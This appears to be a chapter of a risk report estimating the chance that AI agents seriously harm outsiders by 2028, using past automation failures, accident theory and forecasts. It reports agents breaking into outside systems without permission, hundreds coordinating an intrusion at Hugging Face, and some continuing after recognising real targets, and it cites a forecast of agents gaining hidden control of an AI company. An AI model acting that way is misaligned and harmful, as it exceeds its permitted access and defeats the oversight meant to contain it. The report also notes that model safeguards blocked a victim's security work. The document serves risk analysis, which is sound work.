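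The Morris worm reached thousands of computers overnight, but nobody knows how many. The press reported 6,000. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation for Congress, traces that figure to an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines had caught the worm, which someone applied to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The range is wide partly because no organisation was responsible for counting.

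Most of the cost was staff time. The worm didn't destroy files or reveal passwords, but experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased files or quietly altered them for weeks.

Morris soon realised what was happening and phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted instructions for stopping the worm at 3:34 the next morning. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the warning took more than 24 hours to get through. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but cut them off from advice. Staff at Purdue University discovered that the first repair was incomplete. People at Berkeley and MIT had known this for 12 hours but had not told everyone. University experts still cleared the worm from most sites within two days.

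### The Flash Crash, 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account, which begins with a mutual fund company selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

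This rule could speed up a fall in prices. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If other firms' programs then traded rapidly with each other and pushed volume to 50,000, the program would try to sell 4,500, even with no new buyers. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

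An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Its price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. But many individual shares and funds kept falling because sell orders were still arriving and few buyers were left. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades but let those with smaller price changes stand, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back.

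The market may have failed in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 without any firm's program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues compared that day's trading with the previous three days, using records that identified every account. The most active high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, responded to price changes in the same way as before. They and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't absorb an order to sell 75,000.

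The cause is still disputed. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by repeatedly placing large sell orders he didn't intend to fill. If they were right, both a person's deception and the interaction of programs contributed to the crash.

### Knight Capital, 2012

In 2005 engineers at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, moved a section of code in the program that sent its orders to the market. This broke an old function that the firm no longer used, but they left it in place. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the firm's eight servers.

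When the market opened on 1 August, orders intended for the new code triggered the broken function on the eighth server. The function didn't register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, found that Knight sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each one. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

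Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent 97 emails that identified an error and mentioned the program involved. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there too.

Knight Capital's IT failure affected other investors by disrupting the prices of more than 140 stocks, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. But Knight bore most of the loss. A group of investors rescued it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, Getco.

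### The CrowdStrike outage, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where one fault can crash the whole computer. The company regularly updates this software with small files that describe new threats. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a feature introduced in February, which was defined as having 21 inputs although the software supplied only 20. The tests didn't reveal this because they put a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st position, so the software didn't read the missing input. Several real updates also used the wildcard and caused no trouble. The July file was the first to put a specific value there, so the software tried to read the missing input beyond the end of its list, and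 Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had another program that checked each file before release, but that program was also wrongly designed for 21 inputs. Extra checks add little protection when they have the same flaw.

Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). That share understates the harm because many of the machines belonged to airlines, healthcare organisations and government agencies, which TechTarget lists among those disrupted. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

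CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Staff generally had to repair each machine by hand, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows software to be back online.

### Were the three conditions present?

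The table compares the four failures with Endeavor Intelligence's three conditions. Freedom of action here means how far a program could choose its own steps.

| Failure | Freedom of action | Outdated controls | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Little: it spread unaided but by fixed rules | Yes: nobody coordinated security across the internet | No |
| Flash Crash | Little: programs traded unaided but by fixed rules | Partly: the E-mini had an effective pause, individual shares did not | None known |
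| Knight Capital | Little: the program sent orders without approval | Yes: nothing compared the orders going out with those coming in | Yes: new code a few days earlier |
| CrowdStrike | None: the software crashed while reading a file | Yes: the file went to every customer at once | Yes: a new file, sent worldwide |

None of these programs had anything like an agent's freedom, and two of the failures happened without any known update. So a major failure can happen without high agency or fast updates.

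In the worm's case, slow change was more of a problem. More than a month later, several vendors reportedly still hadn't supplied fixes for the flaws it had used. Later that autumn, intruders broke into other research computers through a different flaw. Berkeley had published a fix in October, but one victim had missed a machine when installing it, and another was waiting for its own vendor's version.

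Weak controls are the only condition common to all four cases. This is less significant as evidence than it looks, because an investigator who knows how a failure happened can nearly always name a control that would have prevented it. A fairer test would also count the firms that had equally weak controls and came to no harm. Other trading firms probably had forgotten code in their systems in 2012, but nobody investigated them because nothing went wrong.

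The failures at Knight and CrowdStrike support the worry about updates. In both cases, a small change exposed a fault that had been there for months or years. The traffic-server failure behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 was similar.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two properties made a system prone to accidents that no amount of care could rule out.

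The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part can spread to others before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can usually wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected that small faults would eventually combine in a way nobody had foreseen and spread too fast to stop. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even though they may be rare.

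Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem. In a complex system, the people on the spot need freedom to improvise, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow strict procedures immediately. An organisation can't fully do both. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that may interact in new ways.

The Flash Crash fits this theory well, CrowdStrike fits it less well, and Knight is somewhere in between. In the Flash Crash, no single program had to malfunction, and prices fell faster than people could work out why. CrowdStrike's software was very tightly coupled to its customers' computers, but one fault did the same thing to every machine, which isn't a complex interaction.

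Critics say the theory explains too few accidents and is hard to test. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in 2001 that even Three Mile Island was largely a management failure. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody passed the lesson on effectively. Hopkins also complained that Perrow's definitions were vague. This is a serious objection, because the theory can't predict failures if people can decide that a system was complex and tightly coupled only after it has failed.

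In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that ran dangerous, complex systems with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their examples included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers.

On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Several people check the same thing, and in an emergency decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. People also report their own mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor admitted to losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere, and the next day the commander praised the sailor at a ceremony.

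The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more strongly, though he had expected the opposite. The lack of any accidental nuclear explosion seems to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many near misses, some of which came from safety measures. For example, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar suddenly went silent, the crew could confirm whether there had been an attack. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed near the station with four hydrogen bombs on board.

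### What the two theories imply for agents

Agents that deal with each other across companies are likely to form a complex system, because each agent's reply can change what the other does next and neither operator can see the whole exchange. In the coffee order described earlier, two agents that each worked correctly on their own still produced the wrong delivery.

How tightly such agents are coupled depends more on companies' choices. A payment that settles immediately couples two companies tightly, but a cooling-off period loosens the link. Companies can also hold large batches of orders for an hour, or avoid running every agent on the same model. If Perrow was right, these measures should do more good than another layer of monitoring. They also slow work down, so companies will be tempted to remove them.

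Aircraft carrier crews normally respond to an unexplained hazard by stopping before they investigate. OpenAI in June 2026 and Knight on the morning of its losses both had warnings but carried on. The Berkeley research suggests giving people who see a problem the power to stop an agent, and rewarding them when they use it.

A carrier's methods would be hard to copy across several companies, though. A carrier has one commander and a crew that trains constantly on the same equipment. Two businesses whose agents trade with each other have separate managers, and either business may change its model without telling the other. The buyer also has little reason to slow down for an error that costs only the supplier money.

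The high-reliability research therefore gives reason for optimism about a single careful operator, but Perrow's theory is a better guide to what might happen between many operators. This doesn't make a disaster inevitable, because Perrow's argument applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and companies can still keep most dealings between agents loosely coupled.

### How agents differ from older programs

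Investigators could work out exactly what the older programs had done. Teams at Berkeley and MIT reconstructed the Morris worm's code within two days, so they knew how every copy would behave. CrowdStrike could state that its particular fault was "now incapable of recurring". An agent's developer can rarely say this, because the same model may stop in one run and carry on in a replay, as Anthropic's research model did. Testing a repaired agent therefore shows how often it still fails, but even a good result can't rule out another failure.

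Agents can also get round obstacles that would stop a fixed program. The worm could infect only two types of computer. At the University of Pennsylvania it made 210 attempts in 12 hours and failed every time, because none of the machines there was vulnerable. It could use only the methods Morris had written into it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept changing their methods until some worked. Anyone judging by older failures is therefore likely to underestimate how far a badly behaved agent could get.

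However, an agent can notice that something is wrong, which Knight's program could not. Faced with something as absurd as 19,000 orders for one customer, an agent might well stop and ask for help. But in the known break-ins, some agents carried on after recognising that their target was real, so an operator can't rely on an agent's judgement in place of a fixed limit. At Knight, simply comparing orders received with orders sent would have caught the problem within seconds.

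Agents have also acted more slowly than trading programs so far, which has given people much more time to stop them. The Flash Crash was over in little more than half an hour, and Knight's losses built up in 45 minutes, but the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted for days. People may have less time as agents get faster or gain control of systems that act instantly, such as payment networks.

The older cases show how failures spread between organisations and how badly those organisations communicate, but they are less useful for estimating how often agents will cause such failures.

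### Disasters that did not happen

People remember automated systems that failed spectacularly and forget the ones that worked, so four famous failures in 36 years can't show how risky automation is. Two contrasting cases help to correct this bias.

For decades, programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, so that 1975 became 75. Many people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read 00 as 1900, and that banks, power grids and aircraft would fail together. The US Department of Commerce put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion. There was no general breakdown when the date came, but some failures were serious for the people involved. In England, a hospital computer miscalculated ages, and more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

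Many of the engineers involved believe that so little happened because the repairs worked. Sceptics, such as the economist John Quiggin, point out that countries and small businesses that spent far less also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters depended less on computers, or used software that American companies had already repaired.

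Both explanations are probably partly right. Engineers found and fixed many real faults, so the problem wasn't imaginary. But if most of the spending had been essential, countries that did little should have suffered more than they did. Similarly, a year without a major agent failure won't show whether the warnings were exaggerated or the precautions worked.

The year 2000 problem was also unusually easy to prepare for, because programmers knew the date and the type of fault and could search their code for it. With AI agents, no deadline forces companies to prepare, and nobody can inspect an agent's model to find out what it will do on an unexpected task.

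Commercial flying is a better example of automation becoming very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to about one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, roughly a 39-fold drop. Better engines, training and accident investigation account for much of this, but the drop came while airlines were also automating a great deal.

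One of the systems that helped, collision avoidance on airliners, works across organisations. If two airliners are on a collision course, their computers exchange signals so that one will climb and the other descend. Each computer then gives the instruction to its own pilots. The system works even when the aircraft belong to companies from different countries, because both aircraft follow the same narrow standard.

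The standard has to cover people as well as machines. In 2002 the pilots of a Russian airliner over Germany followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, despite an alert from their collision-avoidance system to climb. The pilots of a cargo jet followed their own system's alert to descend, and the planes collided, killing 71 people. Aviation authorities then made it clear that pilots must follow the system when it conflicts with a controller.

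A system's good safety record doesn't guarantee that the next change to it will be safe. Boeing gave its 737 MAX a new automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and didn't mention the system in the pilots' manual. Two of the aircraft crashed after faulty readings, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

Aviation shows that independent organisations can run automated systems together very safely. Reaching that level of safety took decades, regulators who could ground aircraft, and investigators with access to the wreckage and flight recorders. Companies that run AI agents have little comparable experience or oversight so far.

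### Does reform need a disaster?

Each of the four failures led to reform, but some of the reforms came much faster than others.

The Morris worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) within about two weeks. The research agency DARPA, part of the US Defense Department, set it up at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to attacks and share information about flaws. CERT began with five people and more than 100 specialists on call, and it could not require anyone to follow its advice.

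The underlying weaknesses lasted much longer. In May 2000, after the ILOVEYOU virus had spread around the world by email, a GAO official again told Congress that the government needed better alerts and coordination (Brock (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*). Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford complained that people still faced many of the same problems.

The exchanges had adopted circuit breakers for the whole market after the crash of October 1987, but the fall in the 2010 Flash Crash wasn't quite large enough to trigger them. Within two weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far, and the first of these began in June 2010. The pauses had side effects, as Perrow might have predicted. On 24 August 2015, a volatile day, the exchanges paused trading in individual stocks and funds more than 1,200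 times, which made it harder to work out what some of the funds were worth.

Regulators also found out fairly quickly what had happened. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) lists preliminary findings dated 18 May and a full report dated 30 September. The investigators could require every firm involved to hand over its trading records, but nobody has equivalent powers over the logs of AI agents.

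The Knight case is a warning against relying on new rules alone. In 2010, two years before the losses, the SEC adopted the rule that Knight broke, which required firms to have controls that would stop mistaken orders. Knight reviewed its controls, but according to the SEC it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale concluded that trading firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves strangely (*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*).

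CrowdStrike fixed the fault within days and then changed how it releases threat files. It now sends each one to a small group of machines first, and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Customers can also choose when to receive the files. Neither idea was new, and CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main software, but it had treated the threat files as routine data that didn't need the same caution.

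The technical solutions mostly existed before the failures. Berkeley had repairs for the worm's flaws within two days, the E-mini already had its five-second pause, and engineers had been releasing software in stages for years. The failures made people more willing to pay for these precautions or accept the delay.

Failures didn't always have to do great harm to prompt reform. The worm destroyed no data and the Flash Crash reversed within the hour, but both led to reform within weeks because people could see that something much worse had nearly happened. The year 2000 problem shows that a precise warning and a fixed date can sometimes prompt reform without any failure.

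Near misses are easier to ignore when fewer people know about them. In 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Washington misread their instructions and almost flew into a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the US government set up a scheme that lets pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA, which passes the lessons on to every airline. AI developers already have plenty of near misses to report, so they could start a similar scheme before a fatal accident.

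## How likely is a failure that seriously harms outsiders?

Any single run of an agent is very unlikely to cause serious harm to outsiders, but people start enormous numbers of runs. The chance that at least one failure will meet the higher threshold by the end of 2028 is probably between 5% and 30%. The range is wide because nobody has measured the quantities that matter most.

### How a small risk adds up

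Suppose each run has a probability p of ending in a break-in, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one break-in in n runs is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of n runs independently has a probability p of ending in a break-in, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same calculation used earlier for the twenty steps.

The first review of hacking tests by Anthropic puts p at about one in 23,500 (six runs in 141,006). Four of the six runs had the same cause, so it may be fairer to count them as one incident, which leaves three incidents in total and halves p.

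| Further runs of the same kind | Chance of a break-in, counting six runs | Counting three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 88% |

A rate calculated from three incidents is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the chance of at least one incident in 100,000 runs could be as low as 36% or as high as 99.8%.

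### Why the result doesn't carry over to ordinary use

If agents broke into systems at Anthropic's rate, a million tasks a day would lead to about 43 break-ins a day, or more than 15,000 a year. Victims often miss small intrusions, but they would probably have noticed some of these. The rate in ordinary use must therefore be much lower.

There are good reasons why it would be. These were hacking tests with an open internet connection and without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's early results suggest those safeguards can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer.

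The runs weren't independent either. For example, suppose there are 100 hacking exercises with 1,000 runs each. Each exercise has a 1% chance of a faulty set-up, and a tenth of the runs in a faulty exercise end in a break-in. The average rate is one in 1,000, so the formula makes a break-in virtually certain over the 100,000 runs. But there is a 37% chance that no exercise is faulty and no break-ins occur. If there are any break-ins, there will be about 160 on average. Shared causes make a failure less likely than the formula implies, but larger when it happens, which matters a lot for the higher threshold.

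The calculation also leaves out how people respond to an incident. Anthropic halted its tests, so it never ran another 100,000 under the same conditions. And the calculation counts a break-in that exposes a few files the same as one that shuts down a hospital.

### Four numbers to multiply

A forecast needs a definition of serious harm that people can check events against. MINT Research (2026) describes a proposed US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security restrict or shut down an AI system after unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Those figures are a sensible choice for the higher threshold, provided that the harm falls on many outsiders. The CrowdStrike outage would easily have met this threshold if an agent had chosen to send out the file. Knight Capital's losses would not have met it, because Knight bore most of them.

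The expected number of serious failures in a year is the product of four quantities:

- the number of agent runs
- the chance that an agent oversteps in a run
- the chance that overstepping affects an outsider
- the chance that the effect is serious and widespread

In an invented example, agents run a billion times a year, overstep in one run in 10,000, and affect outsiders in one in 1,000 of those cases. That makes 100 cases a year that affect outsiders. If one in 10,000 of these did serious harm, the chance of at least one serious failure that year would be about 1%. If one in 100 did, the chance would be about 63%.

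We can learn little about this last number from the known break-ins. None of the dozen or so did serious harm to many people. But even if one break-in in five did such harm, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing a dozen that didn't.

Crime provides a larger sample. The hacker described earlier used agents to break into more than 100 companies, and nobody has reported losses close to $100 million. If one in 30 break-ins did that much damage, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be only about 3%. So the true share is probably lower than one in 30, and it could be one in 100 or one in 100,000.

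### How earlier forecasts turned out

Agents began breaking into outside systems sooner than forecasters expected. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, hosts the question *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), which concerns systems outside an AI's designated environment. In July 2025, 14 people had answered it. Their median date was July 2028, and the middle half of their forecast ran from January 2027 to May 2030. By November the median had moved later, to November 2028. The earliest case now known, one of Anthropic's, happened about two months after that.

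Two other forecasts of unauthorised access were more accurate, but they were also easier to make. In December 2024, with about three weeks of the year left, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) put the chance of a report before 2025 at 5%, and there was none. In April 2025, traders betting play money on Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* put the chance of a report before 2033 at 88%.

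The research firm Forrester's *Predictions 2026* made a more specific forecast, that an agentic AI deployment would cause a public breach and lead to employees being dismissed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* describes the expected event as a publicly disclosed data breach. The Hugging Face intrusion was public, but Forrester was writing about companies putting agents to work, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. PocketOS's lost database fits better if losing data counts as a breach, as well as exposing it. The published accounts of these cases don't mention anyone losing their job as a result, so the forecast was at best half right.

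Experian, which sells help with data breaches, went further and thought AI agents could overtake human error as a major cause of data breaches in 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Agents Could Overtake Human Error as Major Cause of Data Breaches* (2026). Nothing published so far comes close to supporting that. Manifold users could bet on a more reassuring forecast, that people would almost certainly detect and neutralise the first real AI safety incident before it did real harm. Hugging Face detected its intruders only after they had taken private data.

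Overall, agents progressed faster than these forecasts predicted and, where the forecasts covered harm, caused somewhat less of it than predicted. The sample is small, but it is a reason not to assume that faster progress than expected will bring more harm than expected.

### Forecasts of serious harm

No forecast matches the higher threshold exactly. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* sets a matching level of damage but doesn't require the harm to fall on outsiders. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers only harm to the company running the agent. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* and Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* set higher thresholds but include AI systems other than agents. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the $1b question counts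 only direct damage and requires the AI to take part in the decision rather than just help a person.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* draws on the best set of forecasters. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031.

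| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | May 2026 | Loss of control, over $100 million, in 2026 | 25% |
| Manifold | April 2026 | Agent does over $1 billion of damage to its own large company in 2026 | 21% |
| Manifold | October 2025 | $1 billion or 100 deaths by the end of 2026 | 25% |
| Manifold | October 2025 | The same by the end of 2028 | 54% |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | $1 billion or 100 deaths before 2032 | 80% |
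| Forecasting Research Institute | May to June 2026 | $100 billion or 50 deaths by 2031 | 16% to 18% |

By early December, no publicly known agent failure had met any of the thresholds for 2026. The closest to a $100 million loss may be OpenAI's search of its own records. At the reported $500,000 a day, the search would take 200 days to cost that much, and OpenAI, rather than an outsider, is paying for it. A 25% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. If 2026 ends without a billion-dollar incident, the market's October 2025 prices imply a chance of about 39% for the following two years. That seems too high for agents alone, since the market covers other AI systems and only a few dozen people traded in it.

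Surveys can also give much higher numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10%. The highest figure, for dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms.

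The MIT survey's estimate is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where the median expert gave a lower chance to an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. Part of the difference may be that a few very high answers raise an average much more than a median, and that the MIT survey also counted intangible harms. It would be a mistake to use the MIT figures for agents acting across organisations.

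### What insurers are doing

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their behaviour could be better evidence than a survey. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced an exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury from general liability policies. By July more insurers were asking state regulators to allow similar exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The standard exclusion is optional, but the insurer Berkley has introduced one it calls "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

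InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* gives a less alarming explanation, which is that insurers can't price a risk with almost no history of losses. An insurer that can't tell whether the annual risk is 1% or 30% will want to exclude it even if the true figure is 1%. The standard exclusion also applies to chatbots and image generators, and many of the losses from a failed agent would probably be financial losses that it doesn't mention. Jones Day thinks cyber or property insurance may still pay in some cases, such as when a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain.

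Some other insurers, including CFC, now explicitly include AI in their policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Prices for such cover would be much more informative than exclusions. An insurer that charged $1 million a year for $100 million of cover would presumably think the chance of paying out in full was below 1%. But there isn't yet an established market for this cover to provide such prices.

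Insurers may be able to help more by reducing the risk. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD, points out that cyber insurers already ask about a client's safeguards and charge less if they are good. Insurers have a strong reason to do the same for agents, because one flaw in a widely used model could lead to claims from many clients at once.

### Two warnings after the summer

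IST rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale, which runs from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (fundamental compromise of control). Incidents reach Level 2 when they move from a test environment to real systems and several signs point to the same kind of behaviour. In these cases, that behaviour was acquiring resources without permission.

The rating fairly describes what the agents did, but it isn't a probability or a measure of harm. An agent that read one harmless file on a stranger's server could presumably get the same rating. IST's observation that a less well defended victim could easily have suffered greater harm is more useful for a forecast.

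Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, came away more worried. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, but found hundreds working together. In August she judged that leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden presence inside an AI company within six months, and that this could eventually let them take control of it. She told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle" because agents keep getting more capable.

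Cotra has seen more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI, and the point about test environments is convincing. But the six-month forecast is only about what agents will be able to do. It doesn't cover whether they will try, or whether anyone outside the company will soon suffer serious harm.

### The case for a lower estimate

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They argue that AI's risks come mainly from its use rather than its development, and that an organisation will not let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, a robot that took "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" literally might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down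 long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

There is some good evidence for this view. A review of about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and became the most successful, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit were less careful and failed.

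To show why caution is necessary, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This example also counts against their argument, because it shows that hospitals sometimes adopt a system before anyone has shown that it works.

The summer's break-ins are a bigger problem for the argument. They all happened during development, testing or internal work, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider less dangerous than use. Hugging Face also never decided to adopt OpenAI's agents, and an organisation that is careful about its own software can still have someone else's agent break in.

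The modest harm so far is a better reason for a low estimate. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* treats the attack as a failure of control as well as a leap in capability, and companies know how to fix the controls that failed. The harm could still be worse than it looks, but forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 7% chance that it would be confirmed before 2027 that the agents had taken any of OpenAI's model weights.

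People are also learning from the near misses. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved malware, so the company used the Chinese model GLM instead. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as lobbying for open models. The safeguards are still a real problem, because a victim will take longer to stop an intruder if its own tools block the work.

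### How many agents are there, and what can they touch?

Estimates of how many companies use agents vary widely. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the share of organisations deploying agents is still in single digits for almost every business function. CloudTweaks' *Agentic AI security breaches are coming* (2025) cites a 2025 PwC survey in which 79% of companies used agents. The surveys probably counted different things. A company with one experimental agent in its marketing department could count as using agents, even though almost none of its work depends on them.

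The lower figure is more relevant to serious harm, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor. So does the caution of some large organisations. Rakesh Jain of Mass General Brigham, an American hospital system, told Fortune (2025) that human oversight is critical in healthcare and that his organisation was taking a wait-and-see approach. But it was waiting partly to see which agents it could buy from big vendors such as Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow. If thousands of organisations wait and then buy the same few products, adoption will be slow and then sudden, and a single fault could affect all of them.

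Individuals don't need a risk committee's approval to deploy an agent. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes Moltbook, a forum launched in January 2026 where agents post and humans can only read. More than 770,000 agents registered within days, and by early March there were over 2.8 million. Registration is easy, so these figures may greatly overstate how many agents were doing anything useful. They still show that agents can spread quickly outside the organisations Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

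Businesses have been slow to adopt agents, with software development the main exception. Tian says that coding agents now finish real work from start to finish, which fits their large share of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Few of those calls appeared irreversible, but that is only partly reassuring, because companies have adopted agents fastest in the kind of work where a small mistake can spread furthest. Banks, airlines and hospitals all run on software, and a small mistake at CrowdStrike caused a large outage.

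### An estimate to the end of 2028

A failure could reach the higher threshold in two main ways. In the first, an agent doing ordinary work makes a change that takes down a service many others depend on. A rough guess, based on recent outages, is that mistaken changes cause about one failure a year that costs outsiders more than $100 million. If an agent chose the change without a person's approval in 2% to 10% of these cases, agents would cause 0.02 to 0.1 such failures a year this way.

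In the second route, an agent breaks into an outsider's systems and does serious damage. OpenAI alone has reportedly told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, much of it presumably minor, so a plausible figure across all developers and users is 100 real break-ins a year. If between one in 10,000 and one in 2,000 of these caused serious and widespread harm, this route would add 0.01 to 0.05 failures a year. These shares are low because agents that overstep their limits have so far been trying to finish a task, and causing serious harm rarely helps them do so.

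Together, the two routes give 0.03 to 0.15 serious failures a year, or a 6% to 27% chance of at least one over the 25 months to the end of 2028. Rounding outwards to allow for errors in the method gives the 5% to 30% range, and about 15% is a reasonable single guess. This estimate is broadly in line with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which set a much higher bar for financial damage but included attacks that people order. Another case at the lower threshold is close to certain in the same period.

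The next table starts from the middle of these assumptions and changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Agents choose 5% of the changes that cause major outages, and one break-in in 5,000 does serious harm | 14% |
| Agents choose 1% of those changes | 6% |
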